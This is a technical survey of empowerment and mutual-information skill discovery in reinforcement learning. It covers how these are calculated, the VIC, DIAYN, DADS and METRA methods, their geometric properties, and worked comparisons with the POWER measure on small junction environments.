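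*A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) describes the same algorithm as alternating between inferring the action from the outcome and choosing the best action probabilities given that inference. The error shrinks at least as fast as 1 divided by the number of rounds. Every action must start with a positive probability, because each update multiplies the current probability and zero would stay zero. In Jung and colleagues' example with 100 actions, a single update is enough, raising the probability of the unusual action from 1% to 50%.

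### Potential empowerment, effective empowerment and behavior

Ji and colleagues call this capacity "potential empowerment" and contrast it with "effective empowerment", the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves. Suppose an agent at a junction with ten doors has learned only two skills, entering room 1 and entering room 2, and uses them equally often. Its effective empowerment is 1 bit, but its potential empowerment is 3.32 bits.

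Ji and colleagues have the agent choose its skills uniformly. This does not lower the maximum, because several skills can lead to the same behavior. At the junction with the faulty door, an agent with five skills reaches capacity if three of them use door 1 and two use door 2.

The difference matters for comparing agents, because two agents with the same actions and sensors have the same potential empowerment in the same state, even if one is much more competent. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes empowerment as a way to evaluate language model agents without choosing goals in advance, since tests built around specific goals can miss growth in other capabilities. Its example of low empowerment is an agent stuck in a loop, which reaches few states. This agent lacks effective rather than potential empowerment, because a better agent with the same tools could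 reach more states.

An agent that seeks empowerment also does not choose its actions from the input distribution that achieves capacity. On the landing, that distribution has the robot stay half the time and leave half the time, but a robot that seeks high empowerment always stays, because its empowerment in the room is zero. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, call the action sequences in the calculation probing actions. The agent uses them only to work out the empowerment of each state it could enter next, then moves to the state with the most.

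Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, trained agents to reach goals in a gridworld, some starting from the capacity-achieving distribution and others from a policy that seeks empowered states. Both groups learned faster than agents that started from scratch, and the agents that started from the empowerment-seeking policy learned fastest.

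### Fixed sequences and policies that react

In the original definition, known as open-loop empowerment, the agent fixes its whole action sequence in advance and does not react to what it observes along the way. Salge and colleagues expected that letting the agent react would make little difference in most environments.

Tiomkin and colleagues built an environment where letting the robot correct its course makes a large difference to its empowerment. A three-cell bridge with water on both sides connects a narrow corridor to a large open area. Wind sometimes pushes the robot to a random neighboring cell, and a robot that falls into the water can never act again. A fixed sequence of actions can't correct for the wind, so many sequences that would cross the bridge in calm weather end in the water. Open-loop empowerment therefore drops toward the middle of the bridge, and a robot that always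 moves to a state with higher open-loop empowerment never crosses. When the calculation allows corrections, empowerment rises steadily along the bridge.

Their measure, process empowerment, is a maximum over policies that choose each action using everything observed so far. It equals open-loop empowerment when there is no noise, and the gap between the two widened as they added noise. They calculate it with a version of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm that updates a separate policy for each time step. So far this method works only in discrete environments.

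Process empowerment can also count events the agent did not cause, as Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge, because it measures how much the final state depends on the actions and the intermediate observations together. Suppose a lamp turns on or stays off at random on the first step and never changes again. Its state after one step determines its state after two, so observing it adds 1 bit to two-step process empowerment even if the agent cannot affect the lamp. Leaving the observations out of the measured information would fix this, but they do not yet have a similar algorithm for that version.

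Ji and colleagues' definition avoids the problem. Their skills are policies that react to the current state, but the definition measures only how much information the final state gives about which skill the agent chose, and the lamp gives no information about that choice.

### The horizon

The number of steps n can change which states have the highest empowerment. With n = 1, an agent in the middle of a small enclosed room has the same empowerment as one in an open field, because both can move one step in any direction. With a very large n, an agent in the 10 × 10 maze can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits in every cell. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one state to another. Schneider and colleagues found a mostly flat landscape in their gridworld at 32 steps.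 Empowerment still reflects irreversible losses at long horizons. The landing has 1 bit and the locked room has none, no matter how large n is.

To avoid choosing a single horizon, Schneider and colleagues add up empowerment over many horizons and give the longer ones less weight:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

Horizons long enough to give every state equal empowerment add the same amount to every state's score, so the shorter horizons determine the ranking. In the experiments, results with a single horizon depended strongly on its length n, but changing λ made little difference. The experiments used λ = 0.95 throughout.

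Ji and colleagues instead use the state at a random stopping time, with probability 1 − γ of stopping at each step, so each skill's row in the channel table is its normalized occupancy. At a junction with N doors, the agent is still in the corridor with probability 1 − γ when it stops, which reveals nothing about the door it chose. Otherwise its room reveals the door exactly. The corridor's empowerment is therefore

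γ × log₂ N

or 0.9 bits for two doors at γ = 0.9. For the robot on the original landing, the capacity is 0.76 bits. It is less than 1 because a robot that is leaving may stop before it gets through the door.

### Continuous environments

If positions are continuous and movements are exact, two actions that lead to almost the same position count as fully distinguishable. Nearly every state then has the maximum empowerment, the logarithm of the number of action sequences. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little noise to deterministic simulations. They interpret this noise as limited precision in the agent's sensors or movements.

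Their method uses Gaussian processes to learn a model of the environment from recorded transitions. The model predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. The method then runs the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, estimating each action's score from random samples of its predicted outcomes. An agent that uses the resulting empowerment estimates to choose its actions can swing a pendulum up and balance it without any reward. But the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of action sequences, so with five actions, going from three steps to five multiplies it by 625.

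Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, avoid listing sequences by treating the environment as a linear channel with Gaussian noise, one of the few continuous channels with a known solution. In one dimension its capacity is

½ × log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

Neural networks compress observations and action sequences into a form where this linear relationship roughly holds, and the method worked even when the agent saw the pendulum only as images. The result also depends on the assumed noise. Under the formula, if the signal is much stronger than the noise, cutting the noise variance to a hundredth adds about 3.3 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) also provides an efficient algorithm for control problems of this kind.

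The main alternative is to compute a lower bound on empowerment using a discriminator that predicts the agent's actions or skill from the outcome. Zhao and colleagues found that such estimates were accurate in simple systems but could misrepresent how empowerment varies across states in more complicated ones.

Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, attribute the poor results of earlier methods to a discriminator that learns only from the agent's current skills and is therefore inaccurate on very different ones. A more varied set of skills can then receive a lower empowerment estimate than the current set, which discourages the agent from changing. Levy and colleagues give the discriminator the parameters of the policy it is evaluating, and their agents learned significantly more skills than leading methods did. These results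 suggest that loose estimates were a large part of the problem, whereas other researchers have argued that empowerment cannot produce useful skills in continuous environments at all.

Levy and colleagues also use empowerment to learn how to compress observations. If an agent gives every position in a room the same code, "move right" and "move down" can both end almost anywhere, so it is hard to tell from the final position which skill the agent used. Levy and colleagues prove that a compression that keeps everything needed to predict the next observation gives the highest possible average empowerment.

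The agent must estimate empowerment and also find the states where it is highest. As of October 2026, Ji and colleagues knew of no method that found these states at scale in continuous environments with many dimensions. The methods that work at that scale learn skills and maximize effective empowerment instead.

### Does empowerment help with many goals?

Salge and colleagues propose the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, that seeking empowerment produces behavior useful for a range of goals. They support it with examples such as balancing a pole and finding central places in a maze, but say that these are not yet conclusive. They also note an exception when the goal is a state with low empowerment, because an agent that seeks empowerment will not go there. Ji and colleagues have since proved a version of the hypothesis for some finite environments and found counterexamples in others.

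Schneider and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They calculated the empowerment of every state in the gridworld, trained agents to seek it, and then trained the same agents to reach particular goals. With REINFORCE and a basic actor-critic method, two relatively simple algorithms, these agents needed less experience than agents that started from scratch. With DQN they also learned faster and ended up performing better, though the difference was fairly small. With PPO, a more advanced algorithm, there was no clear benefit.

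Schneider and colleagues suggest that empowerment makes learning less erratic, which PPO already does by other means. They expect larger gains in more complex environments, but they have not tested this because empowerment is much harder to calculate there. The goals in their experiments covered every part of the grid, which favors an agent that first heads for well-connected places. An agent whose tasks were mostly in dead ends might benefit less, or even learn more slowly.

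## Skill discovery by maximizing mutual information

An agent can also estimate its influence over the future while it learns how to use that influence. In skill discovery, a single policy receives a code z as an extra input, and each code selects a skill. The agent gets no task reward. Instead, training maximizes the mutual information between the code and the states that the skill leads to:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

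The mutual information between codes and states is large if the agent uses many codes and an observer could work out the code from the states. For a particular set of skills, it is a form of effective empowerment.

### How a classifier supplies the reward

Written as averages, the mutual information is

I(S; Z) = E[log p(z|s)] − E[log p(z)]

The prior p(z) is the probability of choosing skill z, and p(z|s) is the probability that an agent in state s is using skill z. Calculating p(z|s) requires knowing how often every skill visits s, which is impractical in a large environment. A classifier q(z|s) that learns to guess the code from the state can take its place. This can only lower the result, because the difference is an average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative:

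E[log p(z|s)] − E[log q(z|s)] = E[KL(p(z|s) ‖ q(z|s))] ≥ 0

Therefore

I(S; Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

This is the variational lower bound, which David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003. Training the classifier brings the bound closer to the true mutual information. Training the policy raises the bound itself, using the quantity inside the average as its reward:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

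Suppose an agent at the two-door junction has two skills, A and B, and uses them equally often. At first, A happens to choose door 1 with probability 0.6, and B happens to choose door 2 with the same probability. When the agent is in room 1, a well-trained classifier assigns A a probability of 0.6. Skill A therefore earns log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.26 bits in room 1 and log₂(0.4/0.5) = −0.32 bits in room 2, so it learns to choose door 1 more often. By the time each skill chooses its preferred door with probability 0.9, these rewards are 0.85 and −2.32 bits. Training amplifies the small initial difference until the two skills always choose different doors, and the mutual information rises from 0.03 bits to 1 bit.

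The term −log p(z) doesn't depend on the policy, but it matters if the agent can end an episode early. Without it, the reward would never be positive, so the agent would do best to end the episode as soon as possible.

### VIC, DIAYN and DADS

Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende applied the variational bound to fixed action sequences in 2015. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, extended it to policies that react to what they observe. Their method, VIC, measures the mutual information between a skill and the state in which it ends. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) lists the steps of its training loop:

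1. Choose a skill at random from the prior.
2. Follow the skill until it ends.
3. Train the classifier to predict the skill from the starting and final states.
4. Calculate the reward from the classifier's output.
5. Update the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and make the skill more likely in the prior if its reward was high.
6. Begin again from the final state.

The average reward is an estimate of the agent's empowerment. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) converts it into an effective number of skills by raising 2 to the power of the average reward in bits.

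The loop worked in small gridworlds with 30 skills. When Gregor and colleagues used neural networks, it failed unless they alternated between periods of training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. They therefore developed a version without explicit codes, in which one network chooses actions and another tries to infer those actions from the final observation. In a noisy 25 × 25 gridworld with four rooms, an agent that could react to the noise reached the equivalent of 45.9 distinct states, compared with 4.7 for an agent that committed to its actions in advance.

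Another of their environments showed the agent images of two handwritten digits. The agent could change which digits appeared, but the environment picked the handwriting at random. There were 3.6 billion possible images, but the agent's empowerment corresponded to 99.5 states, almost exactly the 100 pairs of digits it could control. As with the flickering lamp, the random variation did not increase empowerment.

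*Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that randomness can still bias the reward in this version during training, so the agent settles on worse behavior. It also shows that learning a model of the environment reduces the bias.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, made three changes to VIC. Their method, DIAYN, rewards the agent in every state instead of only the last one, which gives it more feedback. It keeps the prior uniform. It also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible:

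objective = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S, Z)

The last term pushes skills apart because a skill can act randomly and remain recognizable only if it avoids states that other skills visit. In a gridworld with two skills, the best solution without this term is for each skill to visit the states in half of the grid equally often.

DIAYN learned to make a simulated two-legged runner run forwards and backwards, flip and fall over. One of its skills solved several standard tasks even though training never used the tasks' rewards. A simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, learned to jump and to walk in curves, but none of its skills walked in a straight line. When Eysenbach and colleagues let the classifier see only the Ant's center of mass, the skills became more useful for navigation. Choosing what the classifier sees brings back some of the human choice that the method was supposed to avoid.

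DADS, from Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, expands the mutual information the other way around:

I(S′; Z | S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S, Z)

Here S is the current state and S′ is the next one. Instead of a classifier, DADS trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill. The reward compares this prediction with the average prediction for L randomly chosen skills:

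r = log [q(s′|s, z) / average of q(s′|s, zᵢ)]

The agent receives more reward for changes that are predictable under its own skill and unlikely under others. This reward approximates the variational bound because the average only estimates how likely the next state is overall. When the agent later receives a task, it can use the model to simulate sequences of skills and begin the best one without further training.

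| Method | Mutual information between the skill and | What the network predicts | Prior over skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | The final state | The skill | Learned |
| DIAYN | Each state along the way | The skill | Fixed, uniform |
| DADS | The next state, given the current one | The next state | Fixed |

### Learned and fixed priors

A learned prior lets the agent reach channel capacity in principle, which can require using some skills more often than others, but it can also cause the agent to abandon most of its skills. Eysenbach and colleagues found that an agent trained with VIC soon sampled only a handful of skills, because skills that were already distinctive became more likely and the agent practiced the rest too little to improve them. They call this the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for advantages that build on themselves.

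A fixed uniform prior prevents this but can lose capacity. Ji and colleagues prove that it can with an example equivalent to the junction with the faulty door, where reaching capacity requires choosing door 2 with probability 2/5. Using two equally likely skills loses about 3% of the capacity, and the loss approaches 6% as the faulty door becomes less and less reliable.

With a continuous uniform code, the agent gets the flexibility of a learned prior without having to learn one. Ji and colleagues prove that such a code can reproduce any prior, because the policy can assign any share of the codes to each behavior.

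### Why the reward discourages exploration

The classifier has not been trained on states that the agent has never visited. Gregor and colleagues noticed that it would probably misidentify the skill when the agent first reached such a state, so the agent would receive a low reward for a discovery that might have increased its control.

Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, show that this problem arises even without classifier errors. They analyze an agent that has N skills and estimates all the probabilities perfectly. Its reward can reach log N in a familiar state, or 3 bits for eight skills, but is 0 in a new one. In a maze with narrow passages, versions of DIAYN and DADS mostly learned to visit different parts of the room where they started. The skills covered no more of the maze than a policy with random weights.

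An alternative method separates exploration from skill learning. It starts with a broad set of states, which can come from an exploration policy or existing data. A neural network then assigns codes to regions of these states, and the policy learns to reach the region for each code. The resulting skills covered the maze much better under the same mutual information objective, so the poor coverage in this maze came from how the earlier methods optimized the objective. However, the alternative relies on a separate method to find the states.

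### The geometry of the best skills

The set of best skills has a simple geometric description if one ignores exploration and errors in learning. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, treat skill discovery as assigning a probability to every possible policy. The skills are the policies with probability above zero. Each has a normalized occupancy ρ_z, which is a point in the polytope of reachable occupancies, and their weighted average is ρ̄. The mutual information is the average distance from the skills to this point, measured in KL divergence:

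I(S; Z) = E[KL(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄)]

The best skills always lie at the vertices (corners) of the polytope. Any other occupancy is a mixture of vertices, and replacing it with those vertices in the same proportions does not change ρ̄ but increases the average distance, because KL divergence is convex. Every vertex is optimal for some reward function, so each of the best skills is too.

The best skills are also all equally far from ρ̄. If one were farther away than another, shifting probability from the nearer one to it would increase the mutual information. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm reaches the same balance when the scores of all the actions in use become equal.

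For the robot on the original landing with γ = 0.9, the vertices are (1, 0) for staying and (0.1, 0.9) for leaving. The best average occupancy is about (0.59, 0.41). Both vertices are 0.76 bits from it, so the robot's potential empowerment is 0.76 bits. The midpoint, (0.55, 0.45), is 0.86 bits from staying and 0.65 bits from leaving.

Ji and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If P(s) is the set of all occupancies that the agent can produce from state s, then

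potential empowerment of s = min over q of [max over p in P(s) of KL(p ‖ q)]

The right-hand side is the radius of the smallest KL ball that contains every reachable occupancy. The inner maximum is the distance from a proposed center q to the farthest occupancy, and the outer minimum is the smallest value of this distance over all q. Eysenbach and colleagues compare the problem to placing a facility so that its most distant customer is as close as possible.

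Most of the proof follows from an identity that holds for any set of skills and any q:

E[KL(ρ_z ‖ q)] = I(S; Z) + KL(ρ̄ ‖ q)

Let q be the center of the smallest ball and C its radius. No skill is farther than C from q, so the left side, and therefore the mutual information, is at most C. A standard theorem about channel capacity shows that the mutual information can get arbitrarily close to C. If it equals C, the last term must be zero, so ρ̄ is the center and every skill is exactly C away from it.

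At the junction with N doors, the center has 1 − γ of its occupancy in the corridor and γ/N in each room. Every door's occupancy is γ log₂ N from the center, which matches the junction's potential empowerment. A state with high empowerment is thus one from which the agent can move its occupancy far from the center in several directions. In a gridworld where a key opens additional areas, Ji and colleagues found that an agent seeking such states picked up the key before going to the middle of the room.

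### How many skills there are and which policies they miss

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an environment with |S| states generally yields at most |S| distinct skills, however many codes the agent has. They count |S| unknowns: the common distance and the |S| − 1 free entries of the average occupancy, whose entries must sum to 1. Each skill adds an equation, because its distance from the average must equal the common distance. With |S| skills, the equations determine all the unknowns, and the equation for another skill would generally be inconsistent with them. More skills are possible only if extra vertices happen to lie at exactly the same distance from the average.

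There can be as many as |A|^|S| vertices, where |A| is the number of actions. With 10 states and four actions, there can be about a million vertices, each best for some reward function, but maximizing mutual information yields at most 10 distinct skills. Additional codes only duplicate existing skills.

The number of skills can also be smaller than |S|. Suppose a corridor has three doors that lead to three rooms at random, and the agent must stay in the room it enters. For simplicity, the distances below leave out the time spent in the corridor. Including it would multiply them all by γ.

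| Door | Chance of room 1 | Chance of room 2 | Chance of room 3 | Distance from center (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.55 |

The center is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the average of the first two rows. An agent that maximizes mutual information learns to use only doors 1 and 2. Using all three doors equally often would lower the mutual information from 0.80 to 0.65 bits, because the choice would be harder to infer from the final room. But if only room 3 gives a reward, door 3 reaches it 60% of the time, while each learned skill reaches it 20% of the time.

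Choosing the best skill after learning the task can therefore give a poor result, even if training has worked perfectly. Eysenbach and colleagues tried two simple remedies, and neither finds every vertex. Measuring information about actions as well as states can produce more skills, but in one example it covered only three of six vertices. Training a policy to repeat each possible transition also misses some optimal policies. The researchers knew of no practical algorithm that finds all the vertices.

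### Worst-case regret

The average occupancy of the skills has a guarantee that the individual skills lack. Eysenbach and colleagues consider an agent that starts with some occupancy ρ, learns a reward function r and then changes its behavior to a new occupancy ρ′. Regret is the reward per step that it loses by not behaving optimally. The agent also pays for how far it moves, so its total cost is

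cost(ρ, r) = min over ρ′ of [regret of ρ′ under r + KL(ρ′ ‖ ρ)]

An adversary picks the reward function after seeing the starting point ρ. The theorem is that the ρ with the smallest worst-case cost is the average occupancy ρ̄ of the best skills, and that this cost equals the maximum mutual information.

The agent can always switch completely to the optimal occupancy ρ⁺. It then has no regret and its total loss is KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ), so its loss need never exceed the distance to the farthest reachable occupancy. The adversary can force a loss this large by setting the reward in each state to log(ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)), which makes switching completely the response with the smallest loss. The best starting point therefore minimizes the distance to the farthest occupancy, which makes it the center of the smallest KL ball containing every reachable occupancy.

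For the robot on the landing, the worst-case KL divergence from the center is 0.53 nats (0.76 bits). If the robot starts out always leaving, the divergence can be as large as 2.30 nats when the task rewards staying. If it starts out always staying, the divergence has no limit, because the robot never visits the room. In the example with three doors, the guarantee covers tasks that reward room 3 even though no skill uses door 3, because that door's occupancy has a smaller divergence from the center than either skill's does.

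To start from the average occupancy, the agent only has to pick a skill at random, using the optimal probabilities, and follow it. Adapting is harder, because the agent has to collect data and work out how to adjust its policy. The theorem leaves this out and assumes that the agent can move directly from one occupancy to another, which Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They also assume that each skill can use separate parameters, whereas in practice skills share a network that may be unable to represent some occupancies.

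This guarantee differs from POWER in more than its use of the worst case. POWER averages optimal value over a reward distribution and charges nothing for changing behavior. The regret theorem needs no reward distribution, but it compares different ways to behave from the same state, not different states. Its minimum cost also rises with empowerment, since a larger polytope is harder to prepare for:

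| State, with γ = 0.9 | POWER (uniform rewards) | Smallest worst-case cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a locked room | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two-door junction | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Ten-door junction | 0.91 | 2.99 |

An agent in a locked room has nothing to adapt, so it has no regret under any reward function, however badly it does. Low worst-case regret therefore does not mean that a state is good. The theorem shows how an agent should prepare in a given state but gives no reason to prefer states with high empowerment.

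### Why METRA replaced the objective

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that mutual information is the wrong objective for large environments because it ignores how different the skills' outcomes are. Suppose an agent in the middle of a long hallway has two skills. If one ends a cell to the left and the other a cell to the right, the final state reveals which skill was used, and the mutual information is 1 bit. It is still 1 bit if they end 50 cells away in each direction. The agent has no reason to go farther, which is why methods that maximize mutual information often learn skills that hold slightly different poses.

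METRA replaces the KL divergence in the definition of mutual information with a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It measures the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. This measure works even when the agent sees only images, where pixel differences are a poor measure of how far apart two states are.

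To make this practical, METRA learns a function φ that represents each state as a short vector, with the vectors for neighboring states at most 1 apart. The skill code z is a direction, and the reward is progress in that direction:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The sum of this reward over an episode depends only on the first and last states. In the hallway, φ can be the agent's position, so a skill that ends 50 cells away earns 50 and one that ends in the next cell earns 1. Park and colleagues report that METRA was the first method trained without task rewards to discover varied ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid from images alone.

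In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) reply that METRA's success does not require abandoning mutual information. They point out that METRA's training procedure limits the distance between neighboring states only on average. In a long training run with the Ant, the average squared distance was 0.988, but individual distances varied widely and many exceeded the supposed limit.

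With the limit relaxed in this way, the training objective for φ approximates a contrastive lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions:

E[(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z] − E[log E[exp((φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z′)]]

The left term pulls each movement toward the skill that produced it, and the right term pushes the movement away from randomly chosen skills z′. When Zheng and colleagues trained φ on this bound instead of METRA's objective, the Ant explored just as well.

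METRA's reward for the policy is only the left-hand term of the bound on mutual information. When Zheng and colleagues added the other term, so that the policy maximized the full bound, their agent failed to discover skills. They interpret the shorter reward as a bound on an information bottleneck, which is the mutual information between skills and transitions minus the information that the movement in φ keeps about the transition. Their reply therefore supports using mutual information to learn φ, but it also supports METRA's claim that maximizing mutual information alone does not produce far-reaching skills.

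Zheng and colleagues' own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains φ on the contrastive bound and keeps METRA's reward. Because this reward sums the changes in φ, weighted by z, the agent can learn successor features and evaluate every skill with an inner product. Across six simulated robot tasks, CSF performed about as well as METRA, although METRA was slightly better at moving a humanoid to given goals. CSF performed far worse when any of three alternatives replaced the inner product used to compare movements with skills. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in environments with many objects, more randomness or only partial observations.

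## Small environments where POWER and empowerment agree or disagree

The only choice for an agent at a junction is which of N rooms to stay in forever, so both POWER and empowerment can be calculated exactly. Empowerment is log₂ N bits. POWER is the average of the highest of N rewards, so it also depends on the reward distribution.

### Junctions with one to eight doors

The table compares empowerment with the average best reward for three reward distributions. Uniform rewards lie between 0 and 1. Exponential rewards have a mean of 1 and no upper limit. The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extremes such as a river's highest level in a year, has no upper or lower limit.

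| Doors | Empowerment (bits) | Empowerment (nats) | Best uniform reward | Best exponential reward | Best Gumbel reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.577 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.667 | 1.500 | 1.270 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.386 | 0.800 | 2.083 | 1.964 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.079 | 0.889 | 2.718 | 2.657 |

For uniform rewards the average is N/(N + 1). For exponential rewards it is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

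To see why, suppose N light bulbs have independent, exponentially distributed lifetimes with a mean of one year. The first bulb fails after 1/N years on average. Exponential lifetimes are memoryless, so each remaining bulb still lasts another year on average, and the next failure comes an average of 1/(N − 1) years after the first. This continues until one bulb is left, which lasts another year on average. The longest lifetime therefore averages 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1 years.

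The Gumbel case gives an exact match with empowerment. A standard Gumbel reward is at most x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). The best of N independent rewards is at most x only if all of them are, which has probability

[exp(−e⁻ˣ)]ᴺ = exp(−N e⁻ˣ) = exp(−e^−(x − ln N))

The best reward has the original distribution shifted up by ln N, so its average is ln N plus the average of a single draw.

The average of a single draw follows from the exponential case. The largest of N exponential rewards, minus ln N, is at most x with probability (1 − e⁻ˣ/N)ᴺ once N is large enough, and this approaches exp(−e⁻ˣ) as N grows. The mean of a Gumbel reward is therefore the limit of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N − ln N, which is Euler's constant, about 0.577. So at a junction with standard Gumbel rewards:

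average best reward = ln N + 0.577 = empowerment in nats + 0.577

The match depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would give 2 ln N + 1.154, which still ranks junctions in the same order but is no longer empowerment plus a constant.

Strictly speaking, the exponential and Gumbel columns are not POWER, because their rewards are unbounded. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the paper that introduced POWER, assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and the later version still requires bounded rewards. This matters little for any particular set of junctions. For example, capping exponential rewards at 20 changes the eight-door average by less than a millionth. But no bounded distribution can reproduce the logarithm for every N, because the average best reward can never exceed the bound, while log N grows without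 limit.

The Gumbel formula extends to rooms with different average rewards. If room i has a Gumbel reward moved up by mᵢ, the same multiplication of probabilities gives an average best reward of

ln(e^m₁ + e^m₂ + … + e^m_N) + 0.577

A formula of this kind appears in a theory that has no rewards at all. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, study agents that try to keep their future behavior as varied as possible. In the simplest version, a state's value is the discounted entropy of the agent's future actions. In a deterministic environment, the best achievable value satisfies

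V*(s) = ln Σ exp(γ V*(next state)), summed over the available actions

A room where the agent can only stay has a value of 0, so a junction with N doors to N different rooms of this kind has a value of ln N, the same as its empowerment in nats. The two differ if several doors lead to the same room. If ten doors all lead to one room, the junction's value is ln 10 because the agent has ten actions, but its empowerment is 0 and its POWER with uniform rewards is 1/2.

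### Delay before a choice

Junctions with more doors score higher in every column of the junction table, so all the measures rank junctions in the same order. The measures can still differ in how much an extra door adds to the score, and this matters once junctions differ in some other way.

Suppose the agent has to walk through a passage with no choices before it reaches a junction. Turner and colleagues prove that if the passage takes ℓ steps, POWER at its entrance is

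(1 − γ^ℓ) × average reward + γ^ℓ × POWER of the junction

With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, an agent ten steps from an eight-door junction has a POWER of 0.64. An agent already at a two-door junction has a slightly higher POWER, 0.67.

Under empowerment, the answer depends on the horizon. At ten steps or fewer, the distant junction contributes nothing, so the agent at the entrance has zero empowerment. At eleven steps, its empowerment rises to 3 bits. Ji and colleagues use a version in which the future state is the state at a random stopping time. This version declines gradually with delay, as POWER does, and equals γ^(ℓ+1) log₂ N, which is 0.94 bits for the distant junction and 0.90 for the near one. This ranking is the opposite of POWER's, in a deterministic environment.

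Going from two doors to eight triples the number of bits of empowerment, but multiplies the gain in POWER over having no choice by only 2.3, from 0.167 to 0.389. It therefore takes a longer wait to cancel the advantage of the extra doors in empowerment than in POWER.

### A coin toss between junctions

Chance can also change the ranking. Suppose one action always takes the agent to a three-door junction, while another takes it to a one-door or an eight-door junction with equal probability. An action's POWER score is the expected POWER of the next state. Salge and colleagues likewise define average empowerment as the average of the states' empowerment, weighted by each state's probability.

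| Score | Three doors for certain | One or eight doors | Certain number of doors worth the same as the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rewards | 0.750 | 0.694 | 2.3 |
| Exponential rewards | 1.833 | 1.859 | 3.1 |
| Gumbel rewards | 1.676 | 1.617 | 2.8 |
| Average empowerment (bits) | 1.585 | 1.500 | 2.8 |

The certain option scores higher with uniform rewards, Gumbel rewards and average empowerment, but the toss scores higher with exponential rewards. The last column extends the formulas to fractional numbers of doors. The toss offers 4.5 doors on average, but it is worth fewer than 4.5 certain doors under every score because each extra door adds less than the one before. This effect is strongest with uniform rewards, since the best of three already averages 0.75 and no reward can exceed 1.

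The exponential and Gumbel scores are close at eight doors, but at one door the exponential score is 0.42 higher. Losing the toss therefore lowers the score less with exponential rewards, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

The two measures differ even more clearly when a fair coin toss between one door and four is compared with two doors for certain. Average empowerment is 1 bit for both options, but the option with the higher average value depends on the reward distribution. With uniform rewards, the certain option scores 0.667 and the toss 0.650. With exponential rewards, the order reverses, with 1.500 for the certain option and 1.542 for the toss.

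Averaging over a coin toss is better justified for POWER than for empowerment. POWER is already an average of expected rewards, so averaging over the toss is part of the same calculation. Empowerment is measured in bits, and its definition doesn't imply that an agent should value a toss by its average number of bits. Measuring empowerment by the number of distinguishable outcomes (2 to the power of the number of bits) would rank all states the same way but give the toss a value of 4.5 and the certain option a value of 3. Tiomkin and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, empowerment is only a "pseudo-utility" for a similar reason, though they add that researchers use it as a utility in practice without noticeable harm.

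The average is also a channel capacity here. Suppose the agent decides before the toss which of the eight doors it would take. Half the time its final room identifies which of the eight it chose, and half the time it ends up in the other junction's only room, which reveals nothing about its choice. The capacity is half of 3 bits, or 1.5 bits. This relationship depends on the two junctions leading to different rooms. When noise makes outcomes harder to tell apart, rankings can change in other ways.

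Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' measure can rate the toss differently because it has an optional term, with weight β, that rewards the entropy of the next state. At γ = 0.9, the toss scores higher than the certain option for any β above about 0.08. In one of their simulations, agents in one room moved at random whatever they did, and a higher β made the room more attractive to them. Empowerment does not reward this kind of randomness.

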